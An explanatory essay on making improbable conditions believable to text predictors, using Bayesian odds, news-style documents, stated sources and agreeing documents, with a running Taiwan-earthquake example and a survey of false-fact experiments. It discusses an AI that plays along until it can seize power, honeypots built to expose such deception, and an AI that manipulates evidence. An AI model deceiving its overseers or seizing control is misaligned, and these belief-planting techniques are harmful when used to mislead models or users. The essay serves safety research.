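# Making improbable conditions believable to a text predictor: realistic documents, metadata and gradual steps

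## How a text predictor explains a surprising prompt

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to estimate which words come next. Given the opening of a recipe or a court judgment, it continues the document. A model used this way is a predictor, and the text someone gives it is a prompt. Some people want predictors to do more than finish ordinary documents. They want to describe a situation, called the condition, and then read the newspapers, technical reports and research that people in that situation would go on to write.

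This works only if the predictor continues the text as though the condition were true, and it may not do so when the condition is improbable. When a prompt reports something that rarely happens, the most likely explanation may be that somebody made it up, and the most likely continuation is then whatever usually follows made-up text. For example, a user who wants next year's engineering reports may get the next chapter of a thriller. Proposed remedies include making the prompt look like an authentic document, surrounding it with other documents that agree, labelling it with a date and a web address, and reaching the surprising state through a series of smaller changes. How well any of these can work depends on how a predictor uses a prompt.

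### The world behind the text

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account. It treats the predictor as if it contained a network of hidden states, each representing an aspect of the world that the text never shows directly. Given a prompt, the predictor infers the states of the world that would most probably have produced that text, then predicts what text would follow from those states. The paper offers the network as a way of thinking about the model's behaviour and does not claim that the model actually contains one.

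A predictor may infer more about the past from a prompt than the user expects. Given a prompt in which somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it can infer that the treasure was very probably in the ground yesterday. The inference also depends on what the predictor has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a prompt in which Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family. If its training data mention that he grew up in the Bay, an earthquake becomes a better explanation.

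They call everything between the world and the training data the "camera." The term comes from an earlier report by Paul Christiano and others, about a diamond in a vault and a system that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the pictures can stay the same. For a language model, the camera is a longer chain: people write about some events on the internet, software collects the pages, engineers filter them, and software finally splits the text into the units that the model processes. Prompting the model therefore amounts to asking what text follows the prompt in the camera's output, among all the worlds in which the prompt ends up in the training data.

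A user can condition a text predictor on observations, but never directly on facts. The sentence "an earthquake has struck" is an observation that can support the fact of an earthquake, but it would look the same in a novel. The essay *Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning* explains formally that a prompt only fixes certain words at certain positions in a text, so no arrangement of words can impose the condition "this really happened". Even a genuine-looking web address is just another observation, which somebody could have faked.

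Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) The model generated an explanation that, unfortunately, no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, after a research group in the field, the model instead generated a statement that the report presented a full solution. They point out that this was a prediction of an article that *claims* to solve alignment. They could not tell whether it was also the model's best attempt at a solution.

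### Why anyone wants an improbable world

The demand for improbable conditions comes largely from AI safety research. *Conditioning Generative Models*, a 2022 essay, proposes having a text predictor generate an alignment textbook from a world that had plenty of time to write one. Its prompt describes a history in which humanity bans research on machine-learning capabilities in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, spends 2 per cent of GDP on alignment, and does all this for two thousand years. In the year 4000 researchers finish the textbook. Others then spend a century building proof-checking systems and going through its contents, and the prompt ends where the textbook should begin.

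Nobody thinks that history is likely. The essay's author attributes this partly to people not knowing how to specify a probable world in detail, so each detail they add makes the history less probable. The scheme also depends heavily on the predictor staying accurate under any condition, which the author calls a reason for pause. A follow-up, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, drops that assumption, since a predictor trained on modern text might include aeroplanes in a history where the industrial revolution never happened. It therefore allows conditions only about the time after the training data end, and it proposes smaller changes. In one example, the United States bans the export of AI chip designs, which sets manufacturing back a few years while new factories are built there.

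Hubinger and colleagues add a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a solar flare, a slump in AI research, and nuclear war. These events have to slow AI down in the imagined world and be reasonably probable by the predictor's estimate, but they don't have to be desirable.

A running example of such a condition is a severe earthquake that hits Taiwan some time after the predictor's training data ends and stops chip production there for years. Taiwan's factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. An earthquake works well as an example because it requires no prior change in politics or human values, and even a very good predictor could not have ruled it out in advance. The long stoppage is harder to believe. The *intended world* is the one in which the condition came about the way the user has in mind. In this example, an earthquake stopped the factories and human researchers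 elsewhere kept writing. A world in which a blockade closed the factories and censors called it an earthquake is not the intended one, even though it would produce some of the same headlines.

### Other reasons for the same sentence to exist

Suppose the prompt is one sentence: "A severe earthquake has stopped chip production in Taiwan, and engineers expect the shutdown to last for years." Each explanation of why that sentence was written leads to a different continuation. The examples below are invented.

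| Why the text exists | A continuation that fits |
|---|---|
| Genuine report (the intended world) | Chipmakers in Korea and Arizona began rationing orders on Tuesday. |
| Fiction | Mei-ling read the headline twice, then went to wake her father. |
| Parody | Gamers everywhere held a minute's silence, at sixty frames per second. |
| A prompt | Discuss the effects on the computer industry in 500 words, with headings. |
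| AI authorship | Overall, this event highlights the importance of resilient supply chains. |
| A simulation | At noon the buildings stood up again, and the next run began with a weaker shock. |
| Deliberate deception | Protect your savings now: buy reserved chip stock through the link below. |

The familiar explanations for a surprising prompt are fiction and parody. Hubinger and colleagues observe that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could equally well be a serious prompt or an April Fools' post. They expect more observations to resolve this confusion and consider it a minor problem.

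A predictor may also explain the sentence as a prompt. This is correct, since someone did write it to extract a prediction, and the model's training data may well contain collections of prompts written for earlier models. A predictor that settles on this explanation outputs what a person would add to make the prompt longer, which is useless to nearly everyone. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any user can hide the prompting completely, because some things, such as the factors of a very large number, are far easier to check than to fake. They are more hopeful about a model that recognizes the text as a prompt but still outputs what would follow if the text were real.

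AI authorship becomes a more likely explanation for a surprising prompt as AIs write more of the internet and write it better. Exceptionally strong chess was a sign of exceptional human players in 1990, but of a computer by 2022. In a trial by Hubinger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 once ended an essay on the future of AI by crediting "an AI writer", but it gave a human name when they asked for the author's name at the top of the page. This is weak evidence, because later training may have inclined that model to present itself as an AI. A special difficulty arises if the predictor identifies the text as its *own* output, because whatever it outputs next is then correct by definition and the prediction no longer has anything to do with Taiwan.

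Inconsistencies in a prompt make simulation a more likely explanation. A video with small violations of physics looks like a scene from an animated film, and a prompt whose details cannot all be true invites a similar reading. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a predictor that assigns high probability to its whole training set having come from a simulation. If it did, the people or machines running the simulation could alter the predicted world at any moment. Deception includes the fraudster in the table and, more seriously, an AI system that arranged the evidence, which becomes a more likely explanation as the condition becomes less probable.

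### Believability as odds

Bayes' rule says how a piece of text should move the balance between two explanations. In its odds form it reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Let G stand for the intended world with its genuine report, F for fiction in a world without the earthquake, and T for the text. Then

P(G | T) / P(F | T) = [P(G) / P(F)] × [P(T | G) / P(T | F)].

The prior odds compare the two explanations before the text arrives. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the text is under each of them.

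Suppose the predictor's prior odds for G against F are 1:100,000. Suppose also that the bare sentence is 100 times as probable if the earthquake happened, since a real disaster would fill the news, as it is if the earthquake didn't happen and only novelists wrote about it. The rule then gives posterior odds of (1:100,000) × 100, or 1:1,000. Although the sentence raises the odds of G considerably, F is still 1,000 times as probable, so the predictor treats the sentence as fiction.

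The believability of a condition is the posterior odds of the intended world against all rival explanations combined. In the running example, fiction represents all the rivals; counting prompts, parodies and frauds separately would add to the 1,000 on the right-hand side. A predictor that samples continuations in proportion to these odds would continue the text as a genuine report about once in 1,001 attempts. To make the odds even, the user needs to add features that are jointly 1,000 times as probable in a genuine report as in fiction. Odds of 10:1 in favour require a factor of 10,000. A feature that is equally common in fiction and genuine reports, however vivid, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

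An improbable event can still be believable. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers had a tiny chance of coming up, yet we believe the newspaper that prints them, because a misprint or a hoax would have been no more likely to produce those exact numbers. The earthquake sentence is harder to believe because fiction explains it so easily. Once the predictor has drawn a first sentence from the wrong explanation, that sentence becomes part of the text and counts as further evidence for that explanation. If the sentence has Mei-ling going to wake her father, the text is very unlikely to return to business news.

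### Ideal predictors, base models and assistants

All of this describes an ideal predictor that applies Bayes' rule perfectly to everything it has learned. No such system exists, which raises the question of how closely real networks resemble it.

In small, controlled settings, trained networks closely resemble the ideal predictor. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on strings of symbols from sources whose statistics they had designed, so they could calculate what the ideal predictor would output. In one experiment, each unlabeled string came from one of three families of sources. The ideal predictor averages the families' forecasts, weighted by each family's posterior probability, much as it would weigh report against fiction. After four symbols, the loss of four-layer networks was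 only 0.0052 bits above the ideal in one run and 0.0025 in another.

Feder and Urbanke's test with an unfamiliar source is more informative about surprising prompts. They scrambled the symbols' labels so that the strings no longer had the structure common to all the training strings, but the network kept interpreting them as if they did. After 1,024 symbols, its loss was still 2.309 bits per prediction higher than that of a forecaster that knew the true source. The theory had predicted a gap of 2.237 bits for the ideal predictor. Even with this much evidence, both did poorly because neither had the right explanation among its candidates. A user whose condition resembles nothing in the training data may have the same problem.

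Strings of 64 symbols are very different from English, though. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that the mathematical results hold under stated assumptions and do not prove that arbitrary natural-language prompts trigger Bayesian inference. According to *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), pretrained language models often fail at tasks that require reasoning under uncertainty, and a model can behave in a Bayesian way without any matching computation inside. The odds formula is best used as a guide to which way a feature of the text should shift the odds, and rarely as a source of exact figures.

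The closest real counterpart to the theory's predictor is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Most people use assistants, which are base models that a company has trained further to answer helpfully in a dialogue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing for the AI company Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that an assistant still works much like a predictor, and that the further training refined one character whose replies the assistant predicts. They say they are unsure how complete this account is.

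*Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning* gives a formal reason to take the idea seriously. If the further training rewards certain texts and penalises departures from the original model, and if it runs to its optimum, the new probability of a text x is

π′(x) ∝ π(x) · e^(r(x)/β),

where π(x) is the base model's probability, r(x) the reward and β the weight of the penalty. The exponential term plays the part of the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so the reward acts like evidence. Evidence of what is another matter. A reward for cheerful text might imply a world where people help each other, or one with so little trust that people only sound cheerful.

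The distinction between base models and assistants matters when interpreting experiments. Researchers have mostly used base models to test whether web addresses in the training text help a model, and assistants when trying to plant a false claim through further training. A result from an assistant is evidence about the theory only to the extent that the assistant still behaves as a text predictor.

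Assistants do produce rival explanations for surprising prompts, sometimes explicitly. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) collects the reasoning that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro displayed when it dealt with true news from after its training. The model responded to search results about the American government with "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." It attributed other results to simulation and a test of its abilities, and the year 2026 to "a fictional setting". It still nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the suspicion showed more in its reasoning than in its replies.

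The researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to persuade Gemini 3 that the year was 2025 by showing it news articles, images and screenshots of search results. The model maintained that he was trying to trick it, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’ after refusing to believe it*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the year once it had live access to the internet.

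ChatGPT did something similar after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Wired asked several chatbots about the capture (discussed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web*, 2026). ChatGPT denied that it had happened and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media (quoted in Marcus, *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*). This case may show little more than a failure to search.

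These are anecdotes about assistants, whose suspicion may not come from text prediction. One commenter on the Gemini examples wondered whether it was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker takes over a model by feeding it text that misdescribes its situation. If so, a base model given the same news might not object.

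## Writing the condition as a document from the intended world

To have a predictor continue from an improbable situation, a user has to decide what the prompt should assert before deciding how it should look. Some versions of the situation are far more probable than others, and a more probable version depends less on realistic formatting to be believable.

### Asking for less

*Conditioning Generative Models*, the essay that proposed the two-thousand-year history, also considers a prompt that introduces Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher". The predictor might continue with a helpful Alice, or with an AI that plays along until it can seize power. The essay's author, Adam Jermyn, writes a honeypot, a tempting offer meant to make a deceptive Alice give herself away. He rewrites it twice to make it less surprising.

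In the original version, humanity has committed to cooperate fully with any superhuman AI. Once an AI passes a test that no human can pass, an automated system gives it control of all military hardware and manufacturing centres, which greatly harms humanity. A helpful Alice would refuse this control, while a deceptive one should accept it. But an Alice who sees all of humanity surrendering unquestioningly may well suspect that she is in a simulation.

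The rewrite limits the surrender to the leaders of one country, X, who will cooperate with an AI that helps them destroy country Y. Perhaps X is losing a war and faces destruction itself. Jermyn deliberately left this and any other motive out of the prompt, because each added detail gives Alice another chance to notice something wrong, while the predictor will fill any gap with the most probable details.

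The final version mentions no countries. It asserts only that "there exist opportunities" for a superhuman AI that do significant harm to people and benefit the AI more than harmless ones would. Jermyn defines harm and benefit by lists joined with "or", so any one item from each list is enough. A desperate government would satisfy the condition, and a badly protected military network might too.

Joining possibilities with "or" helps because a broad event is never less probable than a narrower one that it includes. Suppose an earthquake, a fire and a flood were equally likely to stop Taiwan's chip production for years, and never happened together. Then "a natural disaster has stopped production" would be three times as probable as "an earthquake has stopped production". *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) recommends, as a general rule, using the broadest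 condition that is still sufficient for the outcome you want. Specific scenarios help with planning because they make it easier to estimate how likely a condition is, but writing them into the prompt only makes the condition less probable.

A condition that is too broad is not sufficient. "Chip production in Taiwan has stopped" covers the earthquake, but it also covers a blockade, which is no use to someone who wants research from a country at peace.

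Jermyn imagines a model that can condition on observations about the world as well as on the beginning of a text. A real language model receives only text, which creates another problem for his final version. Hardly anybody outside AI safety would write a sentence that begins "There exist opportunities in the world for a superhuman AGI". It reads like a specification, which makes it more likely that somebody wrote it as a prompt. So even when a condition is broad enough to be fairly probable, the document that states it can be very improbable.

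### Why an earthquake needs less explaining

The timing of an earthquake doesn't depend on anything people wrote before the training data ended, so the predictor can assign an earthquake a probability close to its long-run frequency without inferring any further cause.

Changes in human behaviour are harder to make believable because the predictor was trained on so much text about people, including decades of speeches, budgets and newspapers that record what governments want. If a prompt reports that every government has agreed to close its chip factories, that text is evidence against the report. For the report to be true, something must have changed the governments' minds, such as a catastrophe or a secret threat. Each of these events has its own small probability, so the predictor may assign a higher probability to the report being false.

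Some human decisions depend on chance, and Lucassen and Hubinger suggest using hindsight to find them. For example, researchers may have pursued a project that failed over one that would have succeeded, when they could easily have chosen differently. A world in which they chose the better project needs little explanation.

The earthquake explains only half of the running example. It can break the factories, but they stay shut for years only if nobody repairs or replaces them, and the companies would have every reason to do so quickly. If the prompt explains anything, it should explain this delay, preferably with another physical cause, such as ground that has shifted under the foundations, because that is easier to believe than a decision not to rebuild.

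### Choosing the document

Lucassen and Hubinger propose conveying a condition through manufactured documents, chosen by asking what the internet would contain if the condition were true. For a world that has united behind alignment research, they would write press statements, news articles and research publications about the sudden agreement. The prompt would end with the title of a paper, "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030", so that the predictor writes the paper. Several agreeing documents give the predictor more evidence than one, but a single document can already change the odds. For the earthquake, it might begin like this invented report:

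> HSINCHU, Taiwan – Chipmakers in northern Taiwan will not resume full production for at least three years, the economy ministry said on Thursday, after engineers found that last month's earthquake had shifted the foundations of several plants. The ministry had earlier estimated eighteen months.

A news report is the right genre, since a disaster like this would produce thousands of them. The register is flat, the information comes from a ministry, and the layout follows news agency style, with the place in capitals and the main fact in the first sentence. The bare sentence "A severe earthquake has stopped chip production in Taiwan" had left the odds of a genuine report against fiction at 1:1,000. If this format is 20 times as common among genuine reports as in fiction, it raises the odds to 1:50, and the predictor would still continue the text as fiction 50 times out of 51.

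Adding more features of the same format doesn't multiply the odds by 20 each time. If a is the place name in capitals and b the flat register, their joint likelihood ratio is

P(a, b | G) / P(a, b | F) = [P(a | G) / P(a | F)] × [P(b | a, G) / P(b | a, F)],

where G is the genuine report and F is fiction. A novelist who bothers to put the place in capitals will probably imitate the flat register as well. Once the predictor has seen a, the ratio for b may therefore be close to 1.

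The news format is also much better evidence against fiction than against deception. Thrillers seldom keep up a news agency's style for long, but competent hoaxers do, and so do people who have read advice on writing prompts. The format therefore barely helps to distinguish a real report from a hoax or a prompt, because the likelihood ratio is near 1.

The genre affects what the predictor writes next as well as what it infers. A news report will most likely continue as a news report, so a user who wants engineering research should end the prompt with the title or opening of an engineering paper. Such a paper can also mention the condition in passing: "Since the loss of Taiwanese capacity, most laboratories have kept their processors in service for longer." The vagueness is natural because the paper's readers would know what had happened, whereas a news report that didn't name the disaster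 would look odd. However, the sentence fits a blockade as well as it fits the intended disaster.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, describe in detail how to produce such documents, although they used them to train a model and not as prompts. For each false fact, one language model writes a description of a world in which the fact is uncontroversial, lists six to ten key facts and suggests eighteen types of document. Another model writes the documents in six registers, from encyclopedic to casual, and at three lengths. Some state the fact outright, while others elaborate on it, assume it as background or mention it in passing. A final edit removes placeholders, hedging and any allusion to the truth. Removing the hedging may be a mistake in a news report, since genuine reports of disasters often include early estimates and unconfirmed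 figures.

### When detail helps

The many details in the invented report can make it more believable, although this seems to contradict Jermyn's advice to leave details out. Each detail makes the exact text less probable. If five independent details each had an even chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 1 in 32. But believability depends on the odds that the report is genuine rather than fiction, and a detail that is rare in genuine reports can still improve those odds if it is much rarer in fiction.

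The table shows what happens when a user adds one detail to a report with odds of 1:50. The frequencies are invented and apply to texts that already look like news reports.

| Detail | Among genuine reports | In fiction | Likelihood ratio | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry revises its estimate from eighteen months to three years | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 10 | 1:5 |
| It was raining in Hsinchu | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1:50 |
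| An engineer had warned of the danger, but his company ignored him | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1/50 | 1:2,500 |

The revised estimate makes the text 500 times less probable as a genuine report, but it still helps because novelists seldom include revised estimates. Mentioning an engineer whose warning the company ignored hurts badly because, although this happens in real life, such warnings are very common in thrillers.

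*Conditioning Generative Models* uses detail this way in one of its prompts. Jermyn would include 132 theorems with Alice's proofs to rule out the possibility that she is merely overconfident. Any particular set of 132 proofs is extremely improbable, but an overconfident amateur would hardly ever produce a correct set. A sentence claiming that Alice is good at mathematics would not rule out an amateur, who could write it as easily as a good mathematician could.

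Detail doesn't help against a deceiver who can supply whatever the user asks for, because each added detail makes the condition less likely to come about naturally but no harder for the deceiver to meet. Lucassen and Hubinger consider a manipulative AI that anticipates the condition and almost certainly arranges events to meet it. If the condition would come about naturally with probability x, observing it multiplies the odds of manipulation by about 1/x. If those odds start at 1:1,000,000 and x is 1 in 1,000, observing the condition raises them to about 1:1,000. Adding the five even-chance details to the condition makes x 32 times smaller and raises the odds to about 1:31.

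So the two pieces of advice apply to different details. Details that only make the event more specific are best left out. Those that such a document would normally contain are worth including if the rivals rarely produce them and the user can get them right. This is difficult because nobody has seen a real report of this earthquake, and a wrong ministry name could undo all the credibility gained from the format.

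### A title that changed the answer

The "ARC Technical Report" prompt was an early test of changing a document's apparent source. Unlike the plain title, it led a model to generate text announcing a full solution to alignment that included "a set of principles and strategies". Hubinger and colleagues ran the test in or before January 2023 on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model always chose the most probable next word, and published their first attempt with each title.

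One attempt with each title is weak evidence. An earlier draft used a future date in place of the group's name, but the authors removed that example after further tests made them doubt the effect was real. They also tried some of the prompts on the base model, davinci. It mostly repeated itself at temperature zero, but it still seemed to treat the plain title as belonging to something other than a full solution. They don't clearly report what davinci did with the ARC title, so the change may have depended on the further training.

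The authors couldn't tell a real attempt from a claimed one because the two look alike at this level of detail. A report that solves alignment would announce a full solution in its introduction, and so would a report that only claims to. The title and announcement are therefore about equally likely in both cases, giving a likelihood ratio near 1. Telling the reports apart takes evidence that is easy to check and hard to fake, which is why Jermyn would have Alice write out some of her proofs for the user to verify. An essay on principles and strategies contains no such evidence.

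### What models accept in experiments

More recent experiments with larger samples have tested which features of a document influence a model. Researchers usually give an assistant a text that contradicts what it learned in training, or two texts that contradict each other, and record which answer it gives.

Coherence matters a great deal. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that models mostly kept to the answer they had learned when a passage had the correct name replaced with a random name of the same type, but readily accepted a false answer when a model had written the whole passage to support it. Someone who changes "hours" to "years" in a genuine article about a small earthquake may have the same problem, because the rest of the article still describes a small earthquake.

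The evidence on style is mixed. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected 238 contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and 2,208 paragraphs from real websites. They showed models one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and counted how often each paragraph won. Adding scientific references to a paragraph or making its tone more objective had no effect or made it less convincing, compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" Adding an opening sentence that stated which question the paragraph was about made it win considerably more often.

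Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, had a language model write false claims in six styles. Encyclopedia entries and scientific references were more misleading on simple factual questions, while news reports and confident language were more misleading on questions that required combining several facts. The size of these differences is hard to judge because the published comparison for the harder questions rescales the results to make them easier to see. The models' general tendency to follow a document is much clearer. On simple questions they had answered correctly unaided, they kept their answer less than 20 per cent of the time after reading one false text.

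The stated source has a more consistent effect than style. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed style by presenting facts about invented people and places in plain tables. They gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables and measured how the probability of each answer changed when they named a source. The sources were also invented, so the models could not have learned their reputations. Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation. This supports attributing the shutdown to a ministry, though the facts in the tables were equally plausible and the earthquake report is much less plausible than the alternatives.

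*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and place names, and changed the answers in the accompanying documents by varying amounts to make them more or less plausible. When the model's own answer had been right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 31.3 per cent. Models accepted a false answer less often the further it was from their own. Asked for the maximum daily dose of a psychiatric drug, GPT-4o answered 20 milligrams from memory (the correct figure was 30). It accepted a document that gave 45 and rejected one that gave 300. When the correct answer was the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, it adopted "Sandra Gumulya" from an altered document, but not "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

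Wu and colleagues found a similar effect for confidence. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of the model's own answer, its preference for the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. The odds formula predicts roughly this, since a document has to overcome the prior. For the running example, this suggests asking for the shortest shutdown that serves the purpose.

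But a model can follow a document without treating it as genuine, just as a student can answer an exam question "according to the passage" without believing the passage. Most of these studies can't distinguish the two. Wan and colleagues told their models to use only the information in the text. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 relied less on the document when they asked it to use its own judgment.

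Sutradhar and Roger tried to measure the difference between believing a false fact and going along with it. They put false facts in a labelled field of the prompt and counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. In one test with 80 facts, the small open model Qwen3-8B went along with the fact in 30 per cent of its responses, but only 8 per cent counted as belief. It usually mentioned where the information came from. Blatantly false facts were among the hardest to make it accept.

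Their result for recent events applies to the earthquake. Further training on synthetic documents made models much more likely to use a fact from the prompt as their own knowledge, but it worked less well for events dated after the model's training data. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model knows nothing about such events and so attributes them to the prompt. Evidently, a model can fail to treat a fact as its own knowledge even when it knows nothing that contradicts it. They also report that models acted on false facts more often when the facts were in a narrative style. That is a reason to use documents rather than bare assertions, although a narrative style could also make a base model more likely to continue with fiction.

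All the models in these six studies answered questions, and most were assistants. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a base model would continue the earthquake report as news or as a novel. A more direct test would be to give a base model several versions of the report, sample many continuations of each and count how many fall into each genre.

### Signs of fiction and parody

Anyone using a predictor can run a small version of that test by checking its output for signs of fiction. These often appear within a few sentences, when the text reports a person's thoughts or quotes a remark that no journalist could have overheard. Sometimes they are in the material surrounding the story, such as a chapter number, a reader's review or a note that all characters are imaginary. Others take longer to appear. If the ministry's revised estimate turns out to conceal a conspiracy, or every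 later report is more dramatic than the last, the predictor is probably writing fiction.

Parody is harder to recognise because it keeps the format of a news report. The signs are in the content, for example an absurdly exact statistic, an official who admits what officials never admit, or a punchline as the final sentence. An assistant's suspicion may show in phrases like "in this scenario" or "according to the information provided", which resemble the ones Sutradhar and Roger counted as failures.

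A single continuation can easily mislead. At odds of 1:50, the predictor produces a genuine-looking report about once in 51 attempts, and a user who sees that one first will think the prompt works. It takes about 150 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such report. A more reliable test is to sample many continuations, each afresh from the end of the prompt, and measure the share that fit the intended world.

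Asking the model whether the document is real is an unreliable test. Wan and colleagues found little connection between how convincing a model rated a paragraph and how often it chose that paragraph's answer over a conflicting one. In 38 of 195 comparisons by Schuster and colleagues, a model named one kind of source as more credible but favoured the other when it had to choose between facts. Hubinger and colleagues asked an older GPT-3.5 model to judge newspaper excerpts, and it accepted one dated July that reported snowy weather in New York.

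Even without these signs, the predictor may not have inferred the intended world. A careful hoaxer would continue the earthquake report in the same flat style, with the same ministry and sensible figures, so a reader could not tell from the output whether the predictor was continuing a hoax or a real report.

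## Adding further documents that agree

A careful hoaxer can write one convincing news report, but faking a scientific bulletin, a company's accounts and strangers' complaints that all agree with it takes much more work. A user can therefore make an improbable condition more believable by putting several agreeing documents in the prompt, or by training the predictor on thousands of them.

A text predictor might take a post containing an alignment textbook for an April Fools' joke. To make this less likely, Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on seeing the post on several different days, and on not seeing it go up on 1 April. They would also add technical analyses of the textbook from other sources, news articles from reliable outlets, and cryptographically signed statements from alignment researchers that the textbook's solution is valid. They call this "getting more cameras".

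These observations are evidence against different alternative explanations. A joke usually comes down within a day or two, or its author admits it, so a page that is still there a week later is more likely to be serious. This is only weak evidence against fiction, because a novel stays online for years. A long technical review is stronger evidence against fiction, because a novelist may mention that experts admired the textbook but has little reason to write twenty pages on its third chapter.

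### When three documents count as one

The invented news report about the Taiwan earthquake left the odds of a genuine report against fiction at 1:50. Suppose the user adds a bulletin from a seismological institute, a profit warning from a German carmaker that cannot get chips, and a forum thread in which people who build their own computers complain about prices. Suppose also that each is 10 times as probable if the earthquake happened as if somebody invented it. If the three are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

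(1:50) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 20:1.

The predictor would then continue the text as genuine about 95 per cent of the time. This relies on the strong assumption that the documents are independent, meaning that if there had been no earthquake, the existence of one document would not make the others more likely. Three unconnected people would therefore have had to invent the same disaster.

Now suppose that anyone who forged the bulletin would have written the other two as well. The second and third documents are then as probable under forgery as under a real earthquake, and their likelihood ratios are 1:

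(1:50) × 10 × 1 × 1 = 1:5.

The probability of a genuine report is now only about 17 per cent, although the prompt contains exactly the same words.

Most cases lie between these extremes. Let q be the probability that, if the earthquake is an invention and the first document exists, a single forger is producing the whole set. If a forger would supply the remaining documents as reliably as a real earthquake would, the second and third have a joint likelihood ratio of

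1 / [q + (1 − q)/100].

| Chance of a single forger (q) | Joint ratio of documents 2 and 3 | Final odds | Probability of a genuine report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20:1 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | about 50 | about 10:1 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | about 9 | about 1.8:1 | 65% |
| 1 | 1 | 1:5 | 17% |

The joint ratio of the documents added after the first cannot exceed 1/q, however many the user adds. If q is 1 in 10, even a thousand more forum threads could not raise the odds above 2:1. After the first few documents, the user gains more by making a single forger less likely than by adding more documents.

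Unfortunately, a prompt makes a single author rather likely, because all the documents are in one text and somebody must have put them together. Novelists also write documents that support each other, such as the letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings about a vampire in Bram Stoker's *Dracula*. It may help to present the documents in a form that real compilers use, such as a press review or the appendix to a public inquiry, since the predictor can then attribute the collection to someone who didn't write its contents.

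### Evidence that is hard to produce

Signed testimony is meant to make q very small. A digital signature is a string of characters that someone computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but producing it without the secret key is practically impossible. A forger who wanted signatures from ten researchers would need all ten of their secret keys.

Like the forger, the user can't make up a signature that passes the check. A predictor that can run the check would have excellent evidence that the text is fake, while one that can't would have only a block of characters that any novelist could type. The user could persuade real researchers to sign the false statement, but a signature proves only who signed, so the predictor might still treat the statement as part of a prompt that they helped with. Hubinger and colleagues suggest leaving out whatever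 the user can't fake, so that the predictor fills the gap with what is most plausible. They add that the gap may itself reveal that the text is a prompt, since everything missing is hard to fake.

A reader who can follow a mathematical proof needn't trust anybody, so in that respect a proof is better evidence than a signature. The 132 proofs in *Conditioning Generative Models* show that Alice can do mathematics, whoever she is. But the user has to supply them, so they can only show abilities that people already have. To describe a more capable Alice, Jermyn writes a second prompt in which she has solved 47 open problems. In this prompt, three machine proof checkers and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions, but the solutions aren't included.

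That change gives up most of the advantage, because one sentence reports all three programs and seven people, and whoever invented that sentence could have invented all ten. Jermyn has a different worry, that an Alice who had taken over the world could have manipulated the people and programs that checked her work, so he wants to see some of the proofs.

Proofs are also of limited use in the running example, because they are evidence of what someone can do, and no theorem shows that an earthquake happened. The nearest equivalent is a set of measurements that constrain each other. Seismic waves reach stations in Japan, the Philippines and Guam at different times, and those times must all fit a single location and time for the earthquake. Few novelists would bother to calculate them, so a consistent table of arrival times is strong evidence against fiction. It is much weaker evidence against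 a well-prepared prompt, because a seismologist could produce the table with ordinary software.

### Choosing and matching the documents

The added documents should be ones that a single author would be unlikely to fake together. Three news reports in the same style are a poor choice, because anyone who can write one can write all three. The carmaker's profit warning is a better choice because writing it takes some knowledge of accounting, and because it is mostly about car sales and mentions the earthquake in a single clause. Technical documents in Japanese or Dutch would make a single author even less likely.

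The documents have to be consistent with one another. A carmaker writing before the ministry revised its estimate cannot know that the shutdown will last three years. The documents also have to reflect the shutdown's consequences. If the factories stay shut, an advertisement from the following year shouldn't offer a cheap new laptop with next-day delivery.

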